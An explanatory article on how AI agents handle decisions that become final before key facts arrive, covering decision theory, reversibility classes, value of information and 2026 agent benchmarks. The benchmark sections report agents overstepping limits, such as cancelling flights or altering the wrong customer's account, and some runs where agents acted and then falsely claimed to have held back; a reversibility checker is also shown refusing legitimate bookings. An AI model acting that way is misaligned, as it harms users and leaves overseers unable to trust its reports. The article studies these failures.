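# How AI agents should act when they must commit before key information arrives

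## What it means to commit before the information arrives

Some decisions become final before anyone knows the fact that would settle them. Decision theorists have studied this problem since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly with people and firms in mind. It now also arises for AI agents, which are programs, often built on a large language model, that choose and carry out actions rather than only answer questions. An agent that orders stock, sells electricity or runs laboratory equipment will eventually do something it cannot undo, and it will often have to rely on an estimate when it does. The problem is easiest to see in cases that don't involve AI.

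### The order of events

Oil companies had until 10:00 in the morning on 10 March 2026 to submit sealed bids to a federal agency, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), for drilling rights off the US Gulf coast. Under the notice of sale in the Federal Register (2026), a signed bid was legally binding, and a company could withdraw it only by written request before the deadline. Thirteen companies submitted 38 bids, and the high bids came to about $47 million for 25 blocks, according to BOEM's *Big Beautiful Gulf 2 (BBG2) Oil & Gas Lease Sale*. BOEM opened the bids at 9:00 the next day, so bidders learned within a day what their rivals had offered. Learning whether a block was worth the money takes longer, because the winner has to drill a well to find out. The lease runs for an initial five to ten years, depending on the depth of the water, and a winner that has paid the balance of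 its bid cannot ask for it back.

European electricity producers face a similar situation every day. To sell power in the day-ahead market, an auction for the next day's power, a wind farm owner must submit final orders by noon, the deadline that *Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/1222* (2015) sets for each bidding zone. According to *Day-ahead market*, a description by the exchange Nord Pool, prices typically come out at 12:45 or later, along with an obligation to deliver. The wind needed to cover the sale blows between 12 and 36 hours after orders close. If it falls short, the owner can buy the missing power in the intraday market at whatever price is then available.

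Officials must decide whether to order a hurricane evacuation before the forecast is near-certain, because emptying a coast is slow. On Thursday 8 October 2026, officials ordered evacuations in seven counties on Florida's Gulf coast (Wood, 2026, *Officials have ordered evacuations along the Gulf coast in seven counties*). Hurricane Isaias was still approaching, and surge and flooding threatened the coast for the weekend (FireRescue1, 2026, *Hurricane Isaias approaches Gulf Coast, prompting evacuations*). The Conversation's *The science skill and luck behind evacuation order calls* estimates that clearing the Charleston region of South Carolina would take 35 hours in a worst case, and the last cars have to be gone before the tropical-force winds arrive. Regnier (2020), in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, gives 48 to 72 hours as the typical lead time for evacuation decisions.

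The bidder, the wind farm owner and the county official each make a decision, lose the chance to change it, and only then get the information, followed by the result. A decision's revision deadline is the last moment at which it can still be changed. A cutoff is a time set by someone else after which no action, or only a restricted one, is possible. In the lease sale, both fall at 10:00. In the hurricane case, there is a revision deadline but no cutoff, so officials have to work out the deadline by counting back from when the winds will arrive. They can call off an evacuation at any time, though they cannot undo the journeys people have already made. A decision to stay put, however, becomes final once less time remains than an evacuation by road would take.

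A decision becomes a commitment once the revision deadline passes. In 1966 the decision scientist Ron Howard distinguished commitments from mere plans with the phrase "an irrevocable allocation of resources", according to Princeton University's *What is a decision?*. Few actions are strictly irrevocable, so a useful definition has to be a little wider. A commitment is an action that the agent cannot reverse, or can reverse only at a loss that matters to the decision. The wind farm's noon sale is a commitment in this wider sense because the farm would have to pay to reverse it on the intraday market.

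*Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) describes four points on an AI system's time line. The system makes a decision, reaches the deadline for revising it, carries it out and sees the outcome. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant at 13:05 where to have dinner at 20:30 without a reservation. At 18:40 the grid operator announces works that will cut power to the chosen restaurant's district from 19:50. The choice was right when the assistant made it but is wrong by dinner time. The assistant can still switch because the news comes before the revision deadline, but only if something links the notice, which is about a substation, to the choice of restaurant.

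The same work includes a calculation of how much good research at the moment of decision can achieve. If a fact changes at a constant rate λ, the probability that it still holds when the agent acts is at most e^(−λΔ), where Δ is the gap between deciding and acting. At a rate of 0.05 per hour, chosen only for illustration, the ceiling over the seven hours and 25 minutes between the request and the dinner is e^(−0.37), or about 0.69. An assistant that had checked everything perfectly at 13:05 would still find the fact changed by dinner about three times in ten. Only a shorter gap, or news that arrives before the revision deadline, would help.

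Information revealed by a commitment always comes too late to guide that commitment. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) builds this into the mathematics of control systems, where the evidence that justifies a committing action must come from before the action. For example, an oil company may learn a great deal from its first well, but it cannot use that knowledge to decide what to bid for the right to drill.

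### Waiting, asking, or neither

How an agent should handle such a decision depends on what it can still do about the missing information before it commits. Sometimes it can wait to learn more, but loses some of its options by waiting. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a buyer who reviews orders on Monday and again on Thursday. A cheap regular supplier takes orders only on Monday. By Thursday the demand forecast has improved, but only a more expensive, more flexible supplier remains. Orders from either supplier arrive the following Monday, so waiting doesn't delay delivery, and the only cost of the better forecast is the higher price. The paper describes a class of problems in which information improves as the available actions expire. The option value of a choice is the value of keeping it open so that later information can still affect it.

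In other cases the agent can get the information before it acts. An oil company can pay for a seismic survey before it bids, and an AI agent can ask the person it works for a question. The value of information is how much better the agent expects to do if it learns something before acting, and it can easily be zero. A survey is worth nothing to a company that would make the same bid whatever the survey showed. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that being able to switch plans partway helps a planning agent only if, before the irreversible outcome, it observes something that changes its best next step.

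Questions also lose value as work proceeds. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) models an agent that starts a long task with one detail missing, such as the goal or a constraint. C is the share of the actions taken so far that depend on that detail. The model assumes that the agent cannot undo those actions, so an answer is worth at most (1 − C) times what it would have been worth at the start. If C is 0.5, the answer has lost at least half its value. It can be worth even less than this bound if the agent learns of a constraint after breaking it, because the agent may also have to repair the damage.

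Sometimes the agent can neither wait nor ask, or nothing it could learn in time would be enough. Saligrama gives an example of the last case. A controller runs a device that may be healthy or worn. Higher commands earn more and reveal more about the wear, but they use up a heat margin that a worn device cannot spare. While the controller stays within the worn device's margin, the total evidence it can collect has a fixed ceiling, however many rounds it plays. But the evidence it needs before it can safely exceed that margin grows with the number of rounds. Waiting therefore doesn't help, and the controller has to choose based on what it knows.

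The same decision can move from one of these situations to another as time passes. A bidder with two months to go can commission a survey. At 9:55 on the morning of the bid deadline, the day before the sale, it can still withdraw its bid if someone is in the building with a signed letter. At 10:00 it can no longer do anything.

An agent that fails to decide still gets an outcome. Engineers therefore give automated systems a fallback, a preset action for when the agent gives no usable answer in time. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) describes an agent that supervises the production of optical fibre. After each quality measurement, it must accept the sample, reject it or keep tuning before the next step begins. If its answer comes late, the system rejects the sample, so even a prompt answer of "reject" has the same result as no answer. People have fallbacks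 too, though they seldom write them down. BOEM returns a late bid unopened, which leaves the company without a lease, and if no evacuation order comes, many residents will stay at home.

### Expected value and the cost-loss rule

An agent needs a way to compare actions when it can't foresee their results. The usual measure is expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding the products. A ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing has an expected value of 30. The average payout over many such tickets is about 30, though no single ticket pays that amount. An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected value will tend to do best over a long run of decisions.

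Forecasters apply the idea to precautions with the cost-loss rule. Under this rule, an agent should protect against harm when its probability exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. If protection costs 10 and prevents a loss of 50, the agent should protect when the probability is above 10/50, or 0.2. At a probability of 0.3, the expected loss without protection is 0.3 × 50 = 15, which is more than the cost of protection. At 0.1, the expected loss is only 5, so the agent should not protect.

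The threshold can be well below one half, which people who live with the consequences often find hard to accept. An agent that protects whenever the probability of harm is 0.25 will do so unnecessarily three times in four. Those false alarms are an expected result of the policy, not evidence that the agent chose badly. For simplicity, the rule assumes that protection costs the same whether or not the harm comes, and that one loss of 50 is no worse than five losses of 10. If a single loss of 50 would ruin someone, they have good reason to set a threshold below 0.2.

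### A purchase with no refund

The same arithmetic applies to a commitment made in the hope of a gain. Suppose a purchasing agent can buy a batch of goods for 60, with no refund. The batch will be worth 100 if demand is high and 20 if it is low. The agent estimates the probability of high demand at 0.6, and it has to order before it can find out what demand will be.

| Action | Gain if demand is high (0.6) | Gain if demand is low (0.4) | Expected gain |
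|---|---|---|---|
| Buy now | +40 | −40 | +8 |
| Do not buy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The batch has an expected worth of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68, which is 8 more than its price. If those are the only two choices, the agent should buy. It has a 40% chance of losing 40, which the possible gains only narrowly outweigh. The two actions break even when the probability of high demand is 0.5, so buying stops being the better choice if the estimate of 0.6 is too high by 0.1. The agent should therefore want a better estimate, or a few more days, if it can get either at a reasonable price.

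The revision deadline here is the moment the agent places the order. If the agent freezes, crashes or thinks for too long, it buys nothing by default and forgoes an expected gain of 8.

### Where the ideas come from

Probabilities, payoffs and the value of information come from statistical decision theory and from decision analysis, the applied discipline that grew out of it. Howard Raiffa, one of the founders of decision analysis, recounted its history from his own experience in *Decision Analysis* (2002). The theory of waiting has a separate origin in economics. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, worked it out in 1974 for irreversible decisions, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck did much the same for business investment in 1994. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* sets out the standard illustration, a forest that might be converted to farmland. A forest left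 standing this year can still be converted next year, but the farmland cannot be turned back into the same forest. A conventional cost-benefit study compares the two uses as if the choice had to be made today, so it leaves out the value of being able to learn first what the forest is worth. The OECD chapter finds nothing to gain from waiting when delay cannot reduce the uncertainty.

Tests of AI models under time limits are much more recent, and they account for the time spent thinking, which textbook calculations usually leave out. Computer scientists have had a theory of how long to think since at least the early 1990s. In this theory, called rational metareasoning, an agent keeps thinking for as long as the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the loss from delay. Barazandeh and colleagues gave language models simulated laboratory samples to accept or reject, with deadlines between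 2.1 and 60 seconds. They scored the action the system carried out, which was the fallback if the model answered late.

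## Finding out which actions cannot be undone, and by when

An agent that arranges a trip may take dozens of steps, but only a few are commitments. It can repeat, correct or abandon the rest without harm. Anyone deciding how valuable more information would be, or whether waiting is worthwhile, first needs to know which steps are commitments and when each one becomes final.

### Sorting actions by what it takes to undo them

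Researchers published several schemes in 2026 for classifying actions by whether they can be undone. One of the simplest, from *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026), has four classes. Actions in the first class, such as searching for flights, change nothing outside the agent, so there is nothing to undo. A reversible action can be undone exactly, as when an agent deletes a file it created. A compensable action can't be undone exactly, but the agent can make up for it with some expense or inconvenience, for example by cancelling a ticket for a fee or sending a correction after a mistaken email. An irreversible action is one that nobody can make up for without unacceptable losses. Examples are deleting the only copy of some data and, under this scheme, making a payment that has settled.

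The classes describe what an agent has done to the world, not what it believes. An agent built on a language model keeps its working beliefs in its context, the text of its instructions, reasoning and search results so far. Software can cut that text back to any earlier point, and the model then continues as if the later part had never existed. But this doesn't undo the agent's actions. If the agent pays an invoice at step 12 and an engineer resets it to step 10, the money is still gone, and the agent may pay again because its context no longer contains a record of the first payment.

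Zhai and colleagues conclude that the actions an agent has already taken limit how far it can adapt to a change of plan, however capable the model is. For example, a better model cannot recall a delivered email. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions of the classes, but the result is useful to designers, who can add a cancellation function to a tool or move the irreversible steps to the end of the job.

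They also measured how much completed work is lost when a user changes a request late. In simulated tasks such as planning an event, the user revised the request just after the agent had taken its first step that it could not simply reverse. With DeepSeek-V3 as the agent, restarting from scratch discarded an average of 11.4 completed steps per run, compared with 0.8 when the agent went back only to the first step that conflicted with the new request. A separate instance of the same model graded the results almost equally, giving restarting 3.17 out of 5 and going back partway 3.07. Agents that knew the final request from the start scored 3.79, so neither method fully made up for learning it late.

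*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes, R0 to R4, based partly on who can undo them, which the four classes leave open. R0 actions have no outside effect. R1 actions are restorable, meaning that the agent has a complete record of the earlier state and can write it back without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. R2 actions are those the agent can compensate for at a known and limited cost. Recovery from an R3 action needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort, and nothing can repair the effect of an R4 action.

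Under the policy suggested for these classes, an agent takes R0 actions freely, reports R1 actions afterwards, asks before R2 actions unless it has an approved budget, and asks before every R3 action. It never takes an R4 action on its own authority, and it treats any unclassified action as R4.

### Booking a trip, action by action

One test scenario in *Revisable by Design* is a 14-step travel job in which the agent takes eight harmless steps before the first one it could only compensate for. The table below lists the main actions and the class Zhai and colleagues give each one. The last column shows where each would fall under Waghmare and Sufi's criteria.

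| Action | What undoing it takes | Class of four | Class of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for flights and hotels, check visa rules | Nothing | No effect | R0 |
| Draft the itinerary and packing list | Delete the draft or restore an earlier one | Reversible | R1, if a saved version exists |
| Send the itinerary | Send a correction | Compensable | R4, if it goes to an outsider |
| Book the flight and hotel | Cancel, usually for a fee | Compensable | R2, if the fee is known |
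| Pay | Obtain a refund, which the seller may refuse | Irreversible | R3 or R4, depending on the refund terms |

The two schemes differ most on the email. A correction repairs the damage if the only mistake was a wrong departure time, but not if the itinerary revealed a confidential meeting, because the recipient has already read it. A designer therefore has to consider what could go wrong with an action as well as whether an undo command exists.

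The class can also change with time. Suppose the hotel allows free cancellation until 18:00 on the day before arrival, and after that charges for the first night. The booking is reversible at 17:55 and compensable at 18:05, although the agent has done nothing in between. Each entry in the list therefore needs a revision deadline and the cost of reversal before and after it.

With those details, an agent can decide which step to take first. If the flight is non-refundable and the hotel is free to cancel, the agent should reserve the hotel first. If the flight then sells out, it can cancel the hotel. If it bought the flight first, the traveller could end up with a ticket they can't return and nowhere to stay. Cancelling a flight needs the same care as booking one, since the airline may sell the seat to someone else within minutes.

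The list should not become a ban on everything that is hard to undo. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a checker that scores each proposed action from 0 to 1 for how well the agent could reverse it. Compensable actions lose marks for the cost of compensation, irreversible ones score 0, and a sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. The checker refused anything below 0.80. In simulated airline customer service, it raised the average task score of four of the six models by between 0.11 and 0.18. However, the two models that had scored best without it did worse, and across three kinds of work, task scores improved in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and kind of work. Task scores measure completed tasks, not harm avoided, so they can't show whether the checker made the agents safer when it reduced the work they completed. But a customer who asks for a booking wants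 the agent to commit, and a checker that refuses the booking fails that customer.

### When undo does not work

An action should be labeled reversible only if the procedure for undoing it works safely. Waghmare and Sufi tested several recovery procedures and found that some destroyed other people's work. In one test, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased the colleague's edit, in all four versions of the test. A procedure that merged the changes kept the colleague's work, and when both had edited the same line, the merge procedure stopped and left the file unchanged. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added since. Both the restored file and the database looked exactly as they had before the agent acted, so a check against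 the starting state would have passed despite the lost work.

Whether closing a browser tab can be undone depends on the browser and the kind of text field. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a plain form box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

Labels are also hard to agree on. With AI help, Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools that agents can call, putting 333 in R0 and 115 in R4. One of them then rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and agreed with the draft on only 75. Of the 73 ratings that differed, 67 were more severe than the draft. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. No independent reviewer has rated the tools, so a designer who borrows such a list should test the entries that matter under the conditions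 the agent will meet.

### How long the evidence lasts

Once the list shows when each choice becomes final, the next step is to find out how likely the facts behind it are to stay true. Merimi and colleagues put six timestamps on a decision: when the evidence was written, when it was last verified, when the agent decides, when the revision deadline passes, when the agent or user acts, and when the outcome becomes known. The age of the evidence at the moment of action is the time from verification to decision plus the time from decision to action.

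With λ again as the rate at which a fact changes, the earlier formula splits into one factor for each gap:

P(fact holds at action) = e^(−λ × first gap) × e^(−λ × second gap).

Fresh research can reduce the first gap to zero, which makes the first factor 1, so the probability that the fact still holds can be no higher than the second factor. In the restaurant example, the second gap is about seven and a half hours. If the relevant fact changes at a rate of 2% an hour, the highest possible probability is e^(−0.15), or about 86%. If the assistant relied on a listing last checked five hours before it decided, the probability would be about 78%. Checking again at 13:05 would raise it to about 86%.

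Most choices depend on more than one fact. If the dinner requires three independent facts to hold, each changing at 2% an hour, the rates add up and the ceiling drops to about 64%. Facts seldom change at a constant rate, and Merimi and colleagues acknowledge that changes come in bursts. The formula is still useful for roughly comparing which facts are worth watching.

The user in the example can change restaurants until 19:00. If the assistant could verify the fact again then, only 90 minutes would remain before dinner, and the probability that the fact still holds at dinner would rise to 97% at the same 2% rate. But verification alone may not be enough. The works that cut the power begin at 19:50, so if the assistant called the restaurant at 19:00, the lights would still be on and the kitchen open. To learn about the power cut in time, the assistant needs the grid operator's announcement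 about the substation.

### Getting later news to an earlier decision

Merimi and colleagues tested a way to make that connection, called a decision ledger. When the agent decides, it records its choice, the alternatives, the revision deadline, the time of action, the evidence and some background facts. It also writes three to eight watch conditions, which describe events that would overturn the choice. For the restaurant, one might be a power failure at the substation that supplies its district. As each piece of news comes out, a search program compares it with the open decisions and attaches it to the three that match best. At the revision deadline, the model reads any news attached to the decision and keeps or changes its choice. If there is none, the choice stands without another call to the model.

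The accuracy of the whole arrangement depends on the search program and on the model:

A = (1 − π)K + π[ρS + (1 − ρ)L]

Here π is the share of decisions that ought to change, and K is the probability that the model keeps a choice that ought to stand. ρ is the probability that decisive news reaches the right decision. S is the probability that the model switches when that news arrives, and L is the probability that it correctly switches when the news doesn't arrive.

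The test used fictional decisions and news notices so that every right answer would be known. Of the 75 decisions, 48 should change, so π, the share that should change, is 0.64. A model that gets no later news keeps every choice and is right 36% of the time. Matching the news to the name of the chosen option delivered 56% of the decisive notices. For a model that handled all of those notices perfectly, the formula would give 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.56, or about 72%. The three models tested scored between 72.0% and 73.3%.

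A second test used 128 decisions, half of which should have changed, and made the connection harder to find. Some notices called a district by a local nickname or mentioned only something it depends on, like the substation. The table gives the percentage of correct final decisions in both tests.

| News the model received | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Qwen3-235B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
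| **75 decisions** | | | | |
| None | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 | – |
| Keyword match with the decision and its evidence | 97.3 | 98.7 | 85.3 | – |
| Everything | 96.0 | 100.0 | 78.7 | – |
| **128 decisions, less direct news** | | | | |
| None | 50.0 | – | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Keyword match with the decision and its evidence | 78.9 | – | 60.2 | 55.5 |
| The same, plus all background facts | 93.0 | – | 61.7 | 54.7 |
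| The same, plus watch conditions instead | 91.4 | – | 64.1 | 61.7 |
| Everything | 91.4 | – | 56.2 | 56.2 |

When the news named the option or something in its recorded evidence, an ordinary keyword search brought accuracy to between 85% and 99%. In the harder test, the same search found only 62% of the decisive notices. With all the background facts added, it found every one but also brought in many irrelevant notices. For example, if a background note said that a tram line draws power from another substation, the search would match news about that substation to a dinner plan, even if the person planned to walk there. The full background let in 89 of 96 irrelevant notices of this kind. Using the watch conditions instead let in only 20 and still found 92% of the decisive notices. The difference mattered most for Ministral 8B, the smallest model in the table. Claude did about equally well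 with either.

Most of the remaining errors involved timing. The researchers gave the models exactly the notices related to each choice, in cases where none of the notices was a reason to change it. When a notice described a closure that would end before the activity began, Qwen3-235B and Ministral 8B abandoned every choice. When the closure would start after the activity ended, Qwen3-235B kept 31% of its choices and Ministral 8B kept none. Claude kept them all. The weaker models seem to react to closure notices without checking when the closure applies. In the 75-decision test, a rule that discarded notices about changes starting too late raised Qwen3-235B's score from 85.3% to 92.0%, though with so few decisions the gain could be due to chance.

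These percentages probably overstate how well an agent would do with real news. The notices were about a sentence long, usually gave the start and end of a disruption, and were always true. Real reports are longer and vaguer, and some are wrong or planted. In the 75-decision test, the second choice was never disrupted, so an agent that had to switch always had a working alternative. The record also can't help with a dependency that nobody wrote down. The order of the steps should still carry over to real news, since a model cannot act on a notice it never receives.

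### Agents that object after acting

A record of deadlines is of little use to an agent that acts before reading it. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how often agents hold back when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, such as a missing parameter, a broken tool or a record that contradicts another. The agent should carry out the first task and refuse or ask about the second, and it gets credit only if it handles both correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and random guessing earns at most 25%.

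Of the 17 models they tested, all released by May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, almost level with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. GPT-4o was last at 33.0%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but correctly held back on only 59.1% of those they should not have. They were no more likely to hold back correctly when a task involved changing something in the world (58.5%) than when it asked only for a report (61.8%).

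In one task, seven models cancelled a traveller's flight, leaving them without a seat, before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Liu and colleagues counted 115 runs, 2.6% of those that called for restraint, in which an agent went ahead and then claimed to have held back. The rate was much higher for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, at 10.1% and 8.6% of the tasks that involved a change to the world. When the warning sign appeared partway through a task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had already received it in a tool's output.

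Newer models were not always more careful. Successive Claude and Gemini models got better at holding back, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks but worse at holding back.

More recent models did far better in a narrower test. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 16 kinds of request, such as cancelling a named passenger's flight reservation, with a tool that made the action permanent. In some runs two reservations matched the name, and the researchers varied how much the search revealed about the second. They compared 36 earlier models with three of the newest available in October 2026. The table shows how often the agents went ahead, in percent.

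| What the search returned | 36 earlier models, average | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only match | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| One of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| One of two, with a note that others may exist | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both matches | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many earlier models cancelled the reservation they were shown, even though the search result showed that there were two. The newest models opened the second record every time they saw a count, and then never cancelled. But when nothing indicated a second record, they cancelled almost as often as when there was only one. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can read is the same whether one record matches or two, it will act equally often in both cases unless it asks first. Preventing the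 mistake then requires a better search tool or a question to the user.

An agent could also act and then report its doubts while the user can still reverse the action. Zhao and colleagues tested this by telling 13 of the earlier models that they could undo the action and giving them a tool to do so. Models that had previously held back acted more often. Twelve models acted after seeing a count of two, and 11 of them mentioned the other match in at most half of the runs in which they acted. Under an "act, then notify" rule for reversible actions, many users would therefore not have known that they had anything to reverse. The newest models did not take this test.

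The next experiment used a simulated shop with a second customer who had the same name and postcode as the person making the request. When the search returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier models changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest did so in about a fifth. A search that withheld every account until the user gave a matching street address prevented these errors by design. When users knew their address and gave it truthfully, the earlier models completed 66.5% of the tasks with this search, compared with 66.0% when only one customer had that name.

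## Calculating what the missing information is worth

Once an agent knows which of its steps are final, and when, it can work out how much to pay for a missing fact before taking one. Ron Howard explained the reasoning in a 1966 article on information value theory. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, first published in 1961, Raiffa and Schlaifer (2000) had already developed methods for the economics of sampling, where a firm must choose how much data to collect before it acts. In both, the value of information is the most the agent should pay for it, provided the agent cares only about the average result.

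### Perfect and imperfect news

Perfect information settles the question completely. Its value is

Σ p(s) max u(a, s) − max Σ p(s) u(a, s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, p(s) is its probability, and u(a, s) is the gain from action a in that state. The sums are over states and each maximum is over actions. The agent picks the best action for each state separately in the first term, but has to pick one action for all states in the second.

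In the purchasing example, the batch costs 60 and will be worth 100 if demand is high, which has probability 0.6, and 20 if demand is low. An agent that buys now expects to gain 8. If it could learn demand first, it would buy only when demand was high and would expect to gain 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 0 = 24. Perfect information is therefore worth 24 − 8 = 16, all of it from avoiding a loss of 40 in the 40% of cases where demand is low.

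Real sources are seldom perfect, but the figure is useful as an upper limit on what their information is worth. *Information Gathering as a Strategy*, an MIT lecture by de Neufville, presents it this way. A market survey that costs 20 is above that limit, so the agent can turn it down without asking how accurate it is.

For an imperfect source, the agent has to consider each result y that it might get:

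Σ p(y) max Σ p(s | y) u(a, s) − max Σ p(s) u(a, s)

The new term, p(s | y), is the probability of state s after the agent sees result y. Suppose the agent can run a small trial sale that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether demand is high or low. The agent first calculates the probability of each combination of result and demand.

| Trial result | Demand high | Demand low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
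| Favourable | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Unfavourable | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.44 |

Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities by dividing each entry in a row by the row's total. After a favourable result, the probability of high demand is 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86, and buying gains 28.6 on average. After an unfavourable result, it is 0.12/0.44, or about 0.27, and buying loses 18.2 on average, so the agent should decline. Before it knows the result, the agent expects to gain 0.56 × 28.6 + 0.44 × 0 = 16. Buying without the trial gains 8 on average, so the trial is worth 16 − 8 = 8.

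A trial that is right 80% of the time is worth half as much as perfect news. One that is right 70% of the time is worth 4, and one that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because even an unfavourable result lowers the probability of high demand only to 0.5, where buying and not buying are equally good.

### Information that cannot change the action

*An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013; first presented in 1991) uses a probability threshold to identify worthless information when there are two possible actions. Let B be the benefit of acting when the hypothesis is true and C the cost of acting when it is false. The agent should act if the probability of the hypothesis is above C/(C + B). For the purchase, B and C are both 40, so the threshold is 0.5. An observation has no value if the probability would stay on the same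 side of the threshold whatever the result, because the agent would do the same thing anyway.

Information is valuable only if it could change the agent's decision, however much uncertainty it removes. Suppose the batch cost 15 instead of 60. The agent would make a profit of 85 if demand were high and 5 if it were low, so it should buy the batch either way. Learning the demand would remove all of the agent's uncertainty, 0.97 bits, at either price, but this is worth 16 when the batch costs 60 and nothing when it costs 15. An agent that chooses its questions by how uncertain it is about the answers will waste money on questions that can't affect its decision. It should ask only if it can name an answer that would make it act differently.

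### Whether more information can hurt

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information cannot lower the expected value of a lone agent's decision. The agent can always ignore the information and act as it would have without it, so its best action after each result is at least as good as its original choice. An agent that ran the 80% trial and then bought regardless would expect 16 from the favourable results and −8 from the unfavourable ones, for the original total of 8. Declining after an unfavourable result replaces the −8 with zero. Frank Ramsey had anticipated Good's result in an unpublished note, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) discusses another early version, which Hosiasson published in 1931.

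In 1951, Blackwell adopted a definition under which one source is more informative than another if an agent can do at least as well with it, whatever the choices and stakes. This holds exactly when someone could produce the less informative source by adding noise to the other. For example, reversing the result of the 80% trial at random a third of the time gives a trial that is right 60% of the time, so no agent should prefer the 60% trial at the same price. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) extended the theory to experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

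Many pairs of sources have no such ranking. Suppose one survey always gives a favourable result when demand is high, but also does so half the time when demand is low. A second survey always gives an unfavourable result when demand is low, but also does so half the time when demand is high. If a batch costs 60, the first survey is worth 8 and the second is worth 4. If it costs 80, the first is worth nothing and the second is worth 6. An agent has to calculate what each survey is worth for the purchase it is considering, because accuracy alone can't tell it which to choose.

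Good's argument assumes that gathering the information costs nothing and does not affect how the actions turn out. It also assumes that the agent uses what it learns correctly, which language models sometimes fail to do. In the 75-decision test by Merimi and colleagues, for example, Qwen3-235B made more mistakes when given every notice than when given a filtered selection. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what stored information could be worth to an ideal user from what a particular model gains by it, which can be negative.

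Other people further complicate the calculation. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) points out that Blackwell's result concerns a decision-maker facing nature and may fail in games with several players. Suppose the seller of the batch could use the goods itself, and would make 85 from them if demand were high and 15 if it were low, or 57 on average. The seller doesn't know the demand either, and the price is fixed at 60, so it gains slightly by selling to an equally uninformed buyer. But if the seller finds out that the buyer has learned the demand, it knows the buyer will order only when the goods are worth 85 to the seller. It will therefore refuse to sell, and the buyer's expected gain will fall from 8 to zero. If the buyer had learned the demand in secret, its expected gain would have been 24.

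In *The positive value of information*, Neyman (1991) objected that such examples compare two different games. When he placed both situations within one larger game and only one player received better information, that player was never worse off in equilibrium. In the purchasing case, the harm comes from what the seller knows about the buyer. An agent buying from people who can react should therefore count disclosure as a drawback of doing research.

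### How the value falls as the deadline nears

Information is useful only if it arrives before the revision deadline, so its value depends on how long it takes. Suppose the agent can ask for a perfect answer about demand that will take between zero and ten days, with every delay equally likely. If the agent asks ten days before the deadline, the answer is worth the full 16. With five days left, the answer has a one-half chance of arriving in time, so it is worth 8. With one day left, it is worth 1.6. These figures assume that the agent loses nothing by holding back its order, which is often untrue.

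The value also falls as the agent commits in stages. An agent that orders the batch in four equal lots can use the news only for the lots it has not yet ordered. Perfect news is worth 12 after the first lot, 8 after the second and 4 after the third. This is the simplest case of the bound in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, under which information loses value in proportion to the share of the work that already depends on it.

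The same study measured the decline by withholding one detail from an agent's instructions and supplying it at a fixed point in the task. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed in at least one of three attempts. The tool-use tasks take 6 to 20 actions, and the code-repair tasks take up to 121.

| Missing detail | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Supplied at the start |
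|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| Data source, tool use | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| Goal, code repair | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through was almost as good as having it from the start, but by 70% it no longer helped. In code repair, it still helped at 90%, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code that nobody has used yet. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. The timing of the goal made no clear difference in a third set of tasks, which were so hard that agents often failed even with full instructions.

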